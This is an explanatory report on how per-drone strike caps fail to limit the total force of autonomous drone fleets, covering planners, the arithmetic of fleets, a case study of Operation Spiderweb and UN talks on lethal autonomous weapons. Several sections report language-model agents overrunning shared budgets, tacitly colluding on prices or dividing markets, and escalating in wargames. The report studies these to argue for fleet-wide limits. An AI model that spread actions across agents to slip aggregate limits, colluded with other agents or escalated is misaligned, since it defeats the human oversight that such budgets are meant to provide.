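# Fleet-level and per-platform action limits for distributed autonomous forces

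## Action limits and why forces are spread over many machines

An action limit caps how many times autonomous weapons may use force, within a stated period or operation, before a human has to approve more. The limit can apply to each machine separately or to the whole group, and the two can allow very different amounts of force. If a commander wants a fleet of 40 strike drones to carry out at most 12 strikes an hour, but the only limit is one strike an hour for each drone, the fleet can carry out 40 strikes in the first hour without any drone exceeding its limit. All 40 could fall in the same minute, because a limit on one drone doesn't restrict when the others fire.

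The fleet is hypothetical and the arithmetic is simple, 40 times one, but any force built from many separately capped machines has the same gap. Few people have written about limits on whole fleets of weapons. Military and arms-control writers explain why speed and numbers worry them and how groups of drones coordinate. The methods for keeping a shared count across many machines come mostly from distributed computing, and finance has rules against splitting a large action into small ones.

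### Definitions

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, stresses that sensor readings trigger the force, so the user does not know exactly where, when or against what it will be used. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons, similarly covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A conference in November 2026 fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) that a Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, although it relied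 on a map that people had drawn.

An engagement, or strike, is one application of force to one target. A platform is the drone, vehicle or vessel that carries the weapon. A per-platform cap is an action limit that each platform applies only to itself, such as the limit of one strike an hour above. A fleet-level budget, or shared budget, is a single action limit on the total engagements of a group of platforms, such as the commander's limit of 12.

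A planner is software that assigns targets and tasks to one or more platforms. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) sorts swarms by whether they have a single planner. She defines a swarm as a set of separate machines that coordinate and pursue a shared goal as a unit. In a centralised swarm, a planner assigns tasks directly or through layers of subordinate leaders. In a decentralised swarm, the members divide the tasks among themselves, for instance by a vote or an auction, or each member responds to those around it.

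Many of the drone groups that newspapers call swarms don't interact in this way. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for a US Air Force research centre, uses the word only for drones that change their behaviour in response to one another's messages. He calls drones that fly together without doing this "drones en masse". People coordinate them, either live or by programming them beforehand. The example fleet could be of either kind, and the sum is 40 in both cases.

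A budget of 12 strikes can also be either a rate limit or a limit on the running total. If the limit is 12 an hour, the allowance refills, and over a six-hour operation the fleet may strike 72 times without human approval. With only the per-platform caps in force, the same six hours would allow 240 strikes, munitions permitting. If the limit is 12 for the whole operation, the thirteenth strike needs human approval however slowly the first twelve came. The rate limit restrains a sudden burst but does little about a slow mistake that continues for hours. The running total stops a slow mistake after 12 strikes, but it also halts a long operation that is going well until someone with authority grants more. A commander might reasonably want both limits.

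### Why cap machine action at all

The simplest reason for action limits is that machines can strike faster than people can check the strikes. Suppose one reviewer needs five minutes to look at the footage of a strike and decide whether something has gone wrong. If drones carry out 40 strikes in one minute, the reviewer needs three hours and twenty minutes to check them all. Even at one minute per strike, the review would take 40 minutes, during which the drones may strike again.

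*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that if combat moves too fast for the people in charge, the routine errors of war, such as friendly fire, civilian casualties and poor judgement, could become catastrophic before anyone steps in. The paper also points out that a soldier can act on an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas the AI of 2021 could not. AI has improved enormously since then. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI systems might come to handle such guidance, but he preferred to stay cautious. A numerical limit is a much cruder instruction, but software can apply it exactly without understanding what the war is about.

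Forty drones that run the same software and look at the same decoy will also tend to make the same mistake at the same moment, so an error by all 40 is more likely than it would be with 40 separate human crews. Kayser and Pletsch add that in a connected swarm, one malfunctioning drone can pass its error on to the rest.

An opponent who sees 40 explosions cannot tell that each drone stayed within its cap. An article on escalation theory in The Forge, a site of the Australian defence department, treats escalation as a cycle of action and reaction. This supports a limit on the total, since the total is what the other side suffers. But the article also adopts Richard Smoke's account, in which an act escalates a conflict when it crosses a boundary that both sides recognise, whatever its size. That is a good reason to doubt any limit that only counts actions. In February 2018 a single Iranian drone,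 which a budget of 12 would have permitted, entered Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and struck the base it had come from, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel then hit air defences and military positions near Damascus.

The article also reports wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less harshly for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. This suggests that fighting between machines may be less likely to escalate, though the games tested responses to losing drones, not to being struck by them. On this evidence, a cap is better justified as a limit on how much can go wrong before a person checks than as a safeguard against escalation.

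### The "flash war" comparison

The best-known argument about speed compares autonomous weapons to automated stock trading. On May 6, 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) made the comparison early. In the crash, a fund's automated program took 20 minutes to sell futures contracts that would normally have taken five hours. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and resold them almost at once. Prices plunged and ordinary buyers withdrew. The essay argued that autonomous weapons reacting to each other in a similar loop could start a "flash war".

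An automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause applied to everyone trading that contract, as a fleet-level budget would apply to a whole fleet.

The analogy is weak in several places. Later studies concluded that the fast-trading algorithms worsened the crash but did not cause it, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges. Physical distance also slows weapons down in a way that has no equivalent in trading. Scharre expects that even a heavily automated exchange of missiles would take hours, because missiles and aircraft have to fly to their targets, though he makes an exception for cyberattacks. The most serious weakness is that an exchange can halt every trader at once, while no one has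 the power to halt both sides in a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* concedes this and proposes treaties that would build a common pause into every side's systems. Without such a treaty, a fleet-level budget can stop only its owner's drones.

### Why forces are spread over many machines

If large numbers cause the trouble, a military could buy fewer, bigger machines. European militaries did roughly that for decades. According to Verbruggen, they put quality ahead of quantity until development costs made each weapon so expensive that most militaries could afford only a few. Small, simple drones could make large numbers affordable again. Kallenborn is more cautious about the savings, since longer range, heavier payloads and better control software all raise the price.

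Spreading a force over many machines also helps it survive losses. When one member of a swarm fails, others can take over its task, and a decentralised swarm has no single leader for the enemy to destroy. Kayser and Pletsch report that militaries regard swarm drones as "attritable", meaning cheap enough that some can be lost without the mission failing, and that a few people can control many of them.

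The third reason to spread forces over many machines is that they can saturate an air defence, which can track and shoot at only a limited number of targets at once. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian military news site, describes Russian raids that mix hundreds of attack drones with decoys and vary their routes and altitudes, so that the defenders use interceptors even on drones without warheads.

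The reasons for spreading forces over many machines also make per-platform caps looser. Low prices raise the number of platforms, and therefore the number of strikes the caps allow. Saturation requires those strikes to come close together. Expected losses lead commanders to send more platforms than the number of strikes they want. Suppose the commander of the example fleet wants 12 strikes and sends 40 drones because 28 will probably not get through. If the defence turns out to be weak and nearly all of them arrive, the per-platform caps will not limit the total to 12.

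A cap of one strike an hour per drone does not restrict drones that destroy themselves on impact, since none of them can strike twice. It would not have held back any of the 117 small drones that Ukraine used against Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb on June 1, 2025. People had planned that operation for eighteen months, so it was hardly a case of machines acting beyond their owners' intentions, but the cap would also fail to restrict the same number of autonomous drones.

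Progress in autonomy and coordination is easy to misjudge. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that operational military swarms were still a few decades away. In December 2025 Scharre described the drones in Ukraine as mostly remote-controlled and not really cooperating, and thought that small tactical swarms might come in 15 to 20 years. By August 2026 Militarnyi was describing combat use of software from the company Swarmer that lets groups of three, eight or 25 drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves and adjust to losses without a human command for every decision. Russia uses large numbers of drones, but they generally follow assigned routes, and according to Militarnyi there is no public evidence that hundreds of them redistribute targets in flight. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has yet coordinated drones in this way on a large scale.

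### How the members communicate

Members of a fleet can exchange messages in a few ways, and often combine them. In a radio mesh, each drone passes on its neighbours' messages, so no drone needs a radio strong enough to reach all the others. A relay is a platform, usually a high-flying one, that repeats messages between members too far apart or too low to receive each other's signals. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) describes a test in Oklahoma that used both. One large drone climbed and served as the hub of a mesh that joined a ground station to faster strike drones, and the software reassigned targets among them in flight. Satellite links reach beyond the horizon, but each platform must carry a suitable terminal, which adds weight and cost to machines valued for being small and cheap.

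In the last arrangement, the drones have no communication links. They can still follow a synchronised plan, and to people on the ground the attack may look just like a swarm's. Kallenborn counts this as an advantage because an enemy has no messages to disrupt. All the other arrangements use links that an enemy can try to jam.

### The basic trade-off

A per-platform cap works without communication between machines. A drone that has lost all contact can still count its own strikes and stop at one, and engineers can test that on a single machine. But the cap cannot hold the fleet to a total that the commander has chosen. The maximum number of strikes is the number of drones multiplied by the cap, so it is 40 for the example fleet of 40 drones and rises to 60 if 20 more are added under the same rule.

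A shared budget of 12 strikes stays the same whatever the size of the fleet. But whether a drone may strike depends on how many strikes the other 39 have already made. The drones can report their strikes by message, or the commander can divide the budget before launch, giving 12 drones permission for one strike each and the other 28 none. Dividing the budget requires no communication after launch, but a drone with permission may be shot down or find nothing to hit while one without permission flies directly over the target.

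Communication is hardest to guarantee in the forces that most need a fleet-wide count of strikes. Verbruggen notes that militaries find decentralised swarms especially promising because they can work with little bandwidth and without constant contact with an operator. They can do this because each member decides on local information rather than information gathered from the whole swarm, such as the number of strikes the fleet has already carried out.

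## How limits on single platforms add up across a fleet

A fleet of N platforms, each capped at c strikes in a given period, can carry out up to N × c strikes in that period. The caps keep the fleet within a total limit of B strikes only if N × c is no larger than B. If the caps differ between platforms, their sum replaces N × c.

In the example fleet, each drone carries several munitions. The per-drone caps together allow 40 strikes an hour (N × c), but the shared budget (B) is 12, so the fleet could overshoot the budget by up to 28 strikes an hour. The same caps would keep a fleet of 12 or fewer drones within the budget.

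A fleet will usually stay well below its ceiling of N × c, so the gap is easy to miss. Suppose each drone has a one-in-ten chance of finding a target in a quiet hour, independently of the others. The fleet then averages four strikes an hour and exceeds 12 in only about one hour in 11,000. The commander could easily run it for months without noticing that nothing keeps the total to 12. If an enemy column then comes into view of every drone at once and raises each drone's chance of finding a target to nine in ten, the average rises to 36 strikes an hour.

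Expected losses also cannot replace a limit, even when the defence is as strong as the commander expected. If each of the 40 drones independently has a 30% chance of getting through, 12 arrive on average, but more than 12 arrive in about 42% of raids.

The closest published test of this arithmetic comes from business software. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000 under its own rate limit. Their company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable spending. For a short time, a price alert made every agent a hundred times likelier to buy. Every purchase was within the rules, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. A fleet of ten agents was safe, but 200 agents reached 9.7 times the limit and 1,000 agents reached 48 times. When the agents had to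 draw on one shared account, no run went over. The exact multiples depend on the probabilities Mohammadi chose, but for drones too, the excess grows with the number of agents when the individual caps stay the same.

### Lower caps, replacements and resets

Lowering the cap equally for every drone cannot close the gap, because 12 strikes shared among 40 drones is 0.3 of a strike each. A cap of zero would prevent all strikes, and a cap of one would allow 40. To allow 12 strikes and no more with hourly caps alone, the commander would have to let 12 drones strike once each, give the other 28 a cap of zero, and decide which drones should be among the 12.

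Lengthening the period of each drone's limit can bring the fleet's average strike rate down to the intended level, but it doesn't reduce the largest possible burst. If each of 40 drones may strike once every 200 minutes, the fleet averages at most 12 strikes an hour, but all 40 may still strike in the first minute. The fleet then has to wait more than three hours before it can strike again.

A fleet with never more than 12 permitted drones in the air can still exceed 12 strikes in an hour if ground crews replace each drone that has used its strike with a fresh one whose count starts at zero. If the crews replace all 12 every 20 minutes, the fleet can carry out 36 strikes in the hour. N therefore has to include every platform that takes part during the hour. A restart that wipes a drone's count has the same effect as replacing the drone, and a fake identity could too.

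Caps that reset on the hour create another weakness. The 12 drones can each strike at 1:59 and again at 2:00, for 24 strikes in about a minute, and all 40 drones could make 80. A rolling limit prevents this by making each drone wait a full 60 minutes after its last strike. A shared budget that resets on the hour has the same flaw, which a rolling count also fixes.

A second fleet with its own budget of 12 strikes an hour brings the total to 24, and ten such fleets could carry out 120. Fleet budgets add up in the same way as the limits on individual drones. The total can reach 120 while every commander keeps to the limit, and only someone with authority over all ten fleets can decide that this is too many and set an overall budget.

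### How strikes come to be spread over many platforms

A fleet can use many platforms' caps together even when no person is trying to get around the limit and no program is designed to. The simplest example is a central planner that assigns drones to targets to maximize total expected value, with at most one strike per target and at most c strikes per drone.

Suppose three drones, each carrying several munitions, face three targets. The numbers below give the expected value of each possible strike, which is the target's importance multiplied by the chance of destroying it.

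| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Drone B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Drone C | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Without caps, the planner sends drone A against all three targets, for a total value of 24. With a cap of one strike per drone, the best plan sends A against target 1, B against target 2 and C against target 3, for a total value of 22. The cap lowers the total value by two points, but the plan still includes all three strikes. The software treats the cap like fuel or range, as a condition that a valid plan has to meet.

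If someone limits the plan to two strikes in all, the planner drops drone C's strike and the total falls to 16. So a central planner can enforce a fleet-wide limit with one extra condition, provided that someone thinks to add it and the planner controls every drone.

Researchers have built planners of this general kind. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, used an auction rule that sent the nearest defending drone after the scattering target that had fled furthest, then moved on to the next target. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner, built on large language models, whose plans must satisfy resource limits and coordinate several platforms.

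Language models can exceed a total limit even when it is in their instructions. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), agents with a budget rule released plans over the money limit in 15 to 30% of cases. The overruns were small, and a check that reused the data on which the agents had tuned a plan could not detect them. For a limit of 12 strikes, ordinary code that keeps count would be safer than an instruction to the model.

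Drones can also learn to divide the work during training, without anyone programming them to do so. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, simulated agents act by trial and error, and training strengthens behaviour that leads to a higher score. Suppose all the drones share one score for the targets the team destroys, and each loses points for exceeding its own cap of one strike. A drone that has used its strike then does best by leaving the next target to a neighbour that hasn't. Nothing in the score discourages a high total for the team, so forty drones could learn to make forty strikes.

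Designers can build a team-wide limit into training. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for collisions by setting a threshold for the average collision cost per agent. If the same method were used for strikes, the threshold would need to account for fleet size, because an average of 0.3 strikes per drone means 12 strikes for a fleet of 40 but 18 for a fleet of 60. The paper guarantees that violations over K training episodes add up to at most a constant times the square root of K. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks as training goes on, but any single episode may still break the limit.

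Agents that share a goal can still exceed a shared limit. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes teams of three language-model agents in which one planned, one ran commands and one checked the results. Each team was allowed 20 command runs in total. The teams exceeded this limit in all five trials, typically making about three times as many runs as allowed, although each agent had good reasons for the runs it made. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four out of five trials. They stayed within it only when the surrounding software refused the twenty-first run. Five trials is a small sample, but the failure is hard to blame on missing information, since most teams exceeded the limit even when they could see the count.

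The decision to spread a force can also come earlier, from whoever chooses what to buy. Clark and colleagues also simulated battles between two swarms. Doubling the number of attackers doubled their effective strength, but doubling their rate of fire relative to the defenders' added only about half, because strength grew as about the 0.6 power of that relative rate. By that formula, 80 drones that fire once an hour are about a third stronger than 40 that fire twice an hour, although N × c is 80 in both cases. The exponent comes from one simulated scenario, in which the rate of fire was a chance of killing per unit of time, not a cap. Still, it suggests that an owner with a tight per-platform cap would benefit from buying more drones.

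Separate planners may divide the work between them without exchanging any messages. Suppose two planners have 20 drones each, and each can see where the other's strikes land. If one starts with the northern targets, the other does better in the south, where it won't waste strikes on targets that have already been hit. After a few rounds, each has its own area.

After any of these operations, an inspector who examined the drones one at a time would find that each of the 40 had stayed within its limits. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper about AI in finance, shows formally that every component of a system can pass its own check on every decision while the system as a whole breaks a rule that applies to the group. A rule against deliberate evasion would not help, because nobody has evaded anything. Some financial rules avoid this problem by treating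 cooperating actors as one.

### Evidence from pricing experiments

Most of the evidence that separate programs can settle into a joint pattern comes from simulated markets. When two sellers compete, each gains by undercutting the other, and prices fall towards a competitive level. If neither undercuts, both can charge close to a monopoly price. Economists can therefore measure how much the sellers' programs cooperate by how far prices or profits rise above the competitive level.

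Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set such programs against each other in 1,000 simulated sessions per experiment. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. In the main set-up, two sellers chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round and could not communicate. They ended up earning 70 to 90% of the extra profit that full cooperation would have brought. If one cut its price, the other charged low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. Programs without memory made only modest extra profits. At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle.

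Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two sellers an agent based on GPT-4, with plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the rival was also a program, and the agents interacted only through their prices. The experiment tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. Prices settled above the competitive level under both, and were higher when the instructions only stressed profit than when they pointed out that lower prices usually sell more.

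The agents wrote themselves notes between rounds, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether the notes affected pricing, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a warning of that kind. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the main experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

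The effect depends heavily on how many sellers there are and how alike they are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long-term goals raised prices 22% above the competitive level, three raised them 36%, four 11%, and five 3%. The increase for two agents fell to 10% when one had short-term goals, and to 7% when one had less market data than the other. A difference in model size had little effect, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's lead.

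The prices agents set also depend on what they can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of the market, including the rival's prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96 to 99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6% with summaries and hidden prices.

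*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes the nearest parallel to the two imagined planners dividing targets between north and south. Language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them.

### How far the pricing results apply to weapons

The pricing experiments apply only partly to weapons. Sellers are rivals, so high prices last only if something, such as the threat of a price war, outweighs the gain from undercutting. Planners on the same side have no such conflict. If one planner's drones have used up their strikes, it loses nothing when another planner's drones take the remaining targets. A joint pattern should therefore be easier to reach among drones than among sellers, and the breakdown that Keppo and colleagues found at five sellers is weak evidence that 40 drones could not reach one.

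Other differences suggest the opposite. The sellers met the same rival for at least 100 rounds, usually far more, and got exact sales figures after each round. A strike operation may last only a few rounds, with poor information about who hit what. Planners could practice in simulation beforehand, but they would then be close to agents that train together. Bichler and colleagues' results also suggest that planners would be less likely to settle into a pattern if they couldn't see one another's strikes.

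The biggest difference is that high prices need some form of cooperation and 40 strikes do not. Cooperation would mainly make the strikes less wasteful. If 40 drones each pick one of 40 equally attractive targets at random, they hit about 25 different targets on average, because many drones pick the same target as another. If they have learned to divide the targets, they hit all 40. The drones make 40 strikes either way, so even a perfect count of strikes would not reveal the cooperation. The pricing evidence makes it plausible that separate planners could achieve more within a given set of caps, but the case for a fleet-level budget does not depend on that evidence.

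There seems to be no published test of whether military planners, language models or otherwise, learn to spread strikes across platforms under per-platform caps. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models as decision-makers in simulated conflicts, but for legal risk and moral harm. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which models played eight nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated, sometimes to nuclear use, but the game had no per-platform caps.

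A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give several planners their own capped drones and a common list of targets, and vary whether each planner sees the others' strikes. They could then compare the number of strikes and of distinct targets hit with those from a run in which all the planners share one budget.

### Operation Spiderweb

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, shows how much damage many small platforms can do together. Ukraine smuggled 117 remote-controlled drones into Russia and launched them at parked aircraft while the operators were miles away (American University, 2025). *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the drones took off from trucks parked just outside the airfields, some at fuel stations and in laybys. The short flight left Russia's layered air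 defences little time to react.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), and President Zelensky said that half of them were beyond repair, according to Air Data News. A senior NATO official said that 40 aircraft were damaged, including 10 to 13 destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), citing the news outlet Meduza. US officials said that about 20 were hit and 10 or 11 destroyed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

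Analysts' estimates from public images fell between the official figures. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed up to 23, most of them strategic bombers. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, identified four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and a transport plane at one base, Olenegorsk, in radar images taken two days after the attack. All these estimates date from the first days or weeks after the raid. Together they indicate that Russia lost at least ten or so aircraft, and even the low estimates are a heavy loss to inflict with small drones.

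Estimates of the damage in dollars vary just as much. Officials in Kyiv put it at about $7 billion, or roughly $60 million per drone launched. Novaya Gazeta Europe quotes a preliminary estimate of $2 billion from a BBC source, or about $17 million per drone. An action limit that counts strikes would treat each of these drone strikes the same as a strike on an empty truck.

There is no sign that any per-platform cap applied to the operation, so it did not evade one. People flew the drones, though software may have helped. Ukraine's security service said the drones combined AI algorithms with manual control, but TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* could not confirm this.

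A limit on total strikes would have changed the result greatly. By Ukraine's own figures, it hit one aircraft for roughly every three drones launched, so with a limit of 12 strikes it would have hit about four aircraft, or two by the US officials' figures.

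## What existing and proposed rules count

A rule on force can limit what one munition contains, what one weapon system does, how much harm a single strike causes or how many strikes an operation includes. An owner can often comply and still use more force by splitting it into more munitions, systems, strikes or operations. No weapons treaty in force limits the total number of strikes by a fleet. A UN draft from December 2025 comes closest because it would have states limit the number of engagements. In 2026, diplomats disagreed over whether to keep that phrase.

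### A number for each munition

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons but exempts a munition if it holds fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic mechanisms for destroying and deactivating itself.

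These conditions allow at most nine submunitions in each munition but don't limit the number of munitions. A hundred exempt munitions could release 900 submunitions, each against a different vehicle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects across an area. They were not meant to limit the size of a bombardment. The ICRC suggests these conditions and other existing weapons rules as rough baselines for rules on autonomous weapons. But if states copied the number and allowed each drone nine strikes, a fleet of 40 could carry out 360.

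The exemption also shows how a careless count can go wrong on a single drone. Suppose a drone drops one munition whose nine submunitions hit nine trucks. The drone has used one strike and stayed within its cap if its software counts releases, but it has used nine if the software counts each application of force to a target.

### The UN draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In its draft text of December 18, 2025, the group asked states to make sure that the people responsible for LAWS can anticipate and control the weapons' effects. One way is to limit the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The draft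 contains no figure, and it uses "should", so each state would choose its own number.

The phrase has two plausible readings. Since the number is part of the operation's scale, it could cover every engagement in the operation, whichever drones carry them out. The commander of the example fleet would then set the number at 12. But the phrase also ties the number to what the weapon systems can do. If each drone counts as a system, a state could set a limit of one per drone, and the fleet could still carry out 40 strikes.

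On the second reading, the result depends on what counts as one system. The draft describes a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components and "one or more weapons", so it can include several drones. Forty drones that share target data and take orders from one planner look like one system, while forty that fly separate programmed missions and never exchange a message look like 40. The draft gives no test for the many fleets in between, such as drones that exchange their positions only to avoid collisions, or drones that coordinate until jamming cuts their links.

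In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) quotes another version of the definition, which requires only the technological components to be functionally integrated. This wording would make it a little easier to treat drones on a shared network as one system, because the weapons could be part of the combination without being functionally integrated themselves.

The way swarms divide their work is a good reason to count each swarm as one system. For example, a scout drone might find and select a target, and a second drone, which can't select targets, might bomb it. The draft defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target by itself. The pair meets that definition, but neither drone does alone. If each drone counted as a separate system, neither would be an autonomous weapon, and the owner would escape the rules.

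The draft's limits on duration and area have the same weakness as its limit on engagements. If each of 40 drones may operate for an hour and the crew launches them one after another, the fleet can operate for 40 hours. If each drone may patrol its own ten square kilometres, the fleet can cover 400. The limits on time and area in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 would also grow with the fleet if commanders applied them drone by drone. Adding drones doesn't loosen a restriction on target types, since a fleet restricted to radars can't attack anything else, whatever its size.

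### The dispute over the wording

The expert group held its last session in Geneva from August 31 to September 4, 2026. On the second day its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed deleting the text's reference to the number of engagements. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, he wanted to streamline the text and saw no consensus that the phrase was needed, since the text already referred to the scale of the operation.

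Türkiye supported the deletion. Its delegate said the criterion "sits uneasily" with some kinds of operation, including coordinated operations by many platforms, because commanders cannot usefully fix a number in advance. Yet these are the operations in which separate caps fail to limit the total. The objection has some merit for air defence, because a ship's crew cannot know how many missiles an enemy will fire, and a limit of 12 would be disastrous if a thirteenth arrived. It is weaker for a planned attack, where the commander chooses the size of the force and can approve more strikes later.

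The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC asked for the phrase to be restored, as Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had that morning. It argued that the phrase gave useful, concrete guidance on what scale means. Without it, a state could say it had limited an operation's scale by restricting only its area and duration, even if 40 drones could still strike 40 times within one square kilometre and one hour.

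Delegates also disagreed about whether states must apply every measure on the list. The ICRC said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. Canada said that the measures were not cumulative obligations and should depend on context. On Canada's view, a state could limit the area without setting a number, even if the phrase stayed in the text.

The chair also proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with "operate together" in the definition. Germany, Norway, Belgium, Denmark and South Africa supported the change. South Africa liked that the new words covered functions carried out as part of a broader set of systems, while Israel welcomed them because it had found the old words ambiguous and potentially too broad. The two countries could therefore favour the same wording and still disagree on whether a swarm is one system. Read literally,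 "operate together" might even cover drones that follow a synchronised plan without exchanging messages.

UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the session, lists a revision of the text from June 5, draft reports from July 7 and September 3, and the final report. The July draft still included the number of engagements, since the chair proposed removing it from that draft, so the June revision probably included it too. The group adopted the final report by consensus on September 4. It is unconfirmed whether the final report includes the number of engagements or the words "functionally integrated".

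Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose or primary function. He also said that a weapon can fall outside the definition if a person has picked out the particular formation it will attack, but not if the machine makes its own choice within a class of targets. Drones sent against one identified convoy may therefore fall outside the definition, while drones sent against any tanks they find fall within it. None of the understandings he recorded explained when several platforms count as one system.

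Türkiye said in the same meeting that the agreed elements would create no new legal obligations, so even if the phrase was kept, it does not require any state to set a numerical limit.

### The November 2026 review conference

The report then went to the CCW's review conference, where states had to decide what to do with it. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still wanted the text to become the basis for negotiations. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said each state should choose its own forms of human control, and argued such weapons could reduce humanitarian harm. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United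 Kingdom asked for a new mandate with broad support, and China asked for one that every member could accept.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the proposal failed. After a week of talks in Geneva, states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States, which had been expected to oppose negotiations, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

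Edwards cites a count by Stop Killer Robots in which 130 countries support a binding instrument and only about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, oppose one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 66 of them members of the CCW. But any one CCW member can block a decision, and the opponents include some of the countries developing these weapons. The CCW is therefore unlikely to adopt a binding limit on the number of engagements before 2028, if it ever does.

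### When several strikes are one attack

Humanitarian law already applies, and many of its targeting rules govern each "attack". The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. That definition doesn't settle whether a drone that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five.

The ICRC counts one attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, even if the weapon strikes the target several times at once. Three missiles fired together at one tank are one attack, but they would be three if each were fired at a different tank. The attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and activation is their last chance to do so before the weapon selects a target. The ICRC finds support for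 this starting point in an earlier treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

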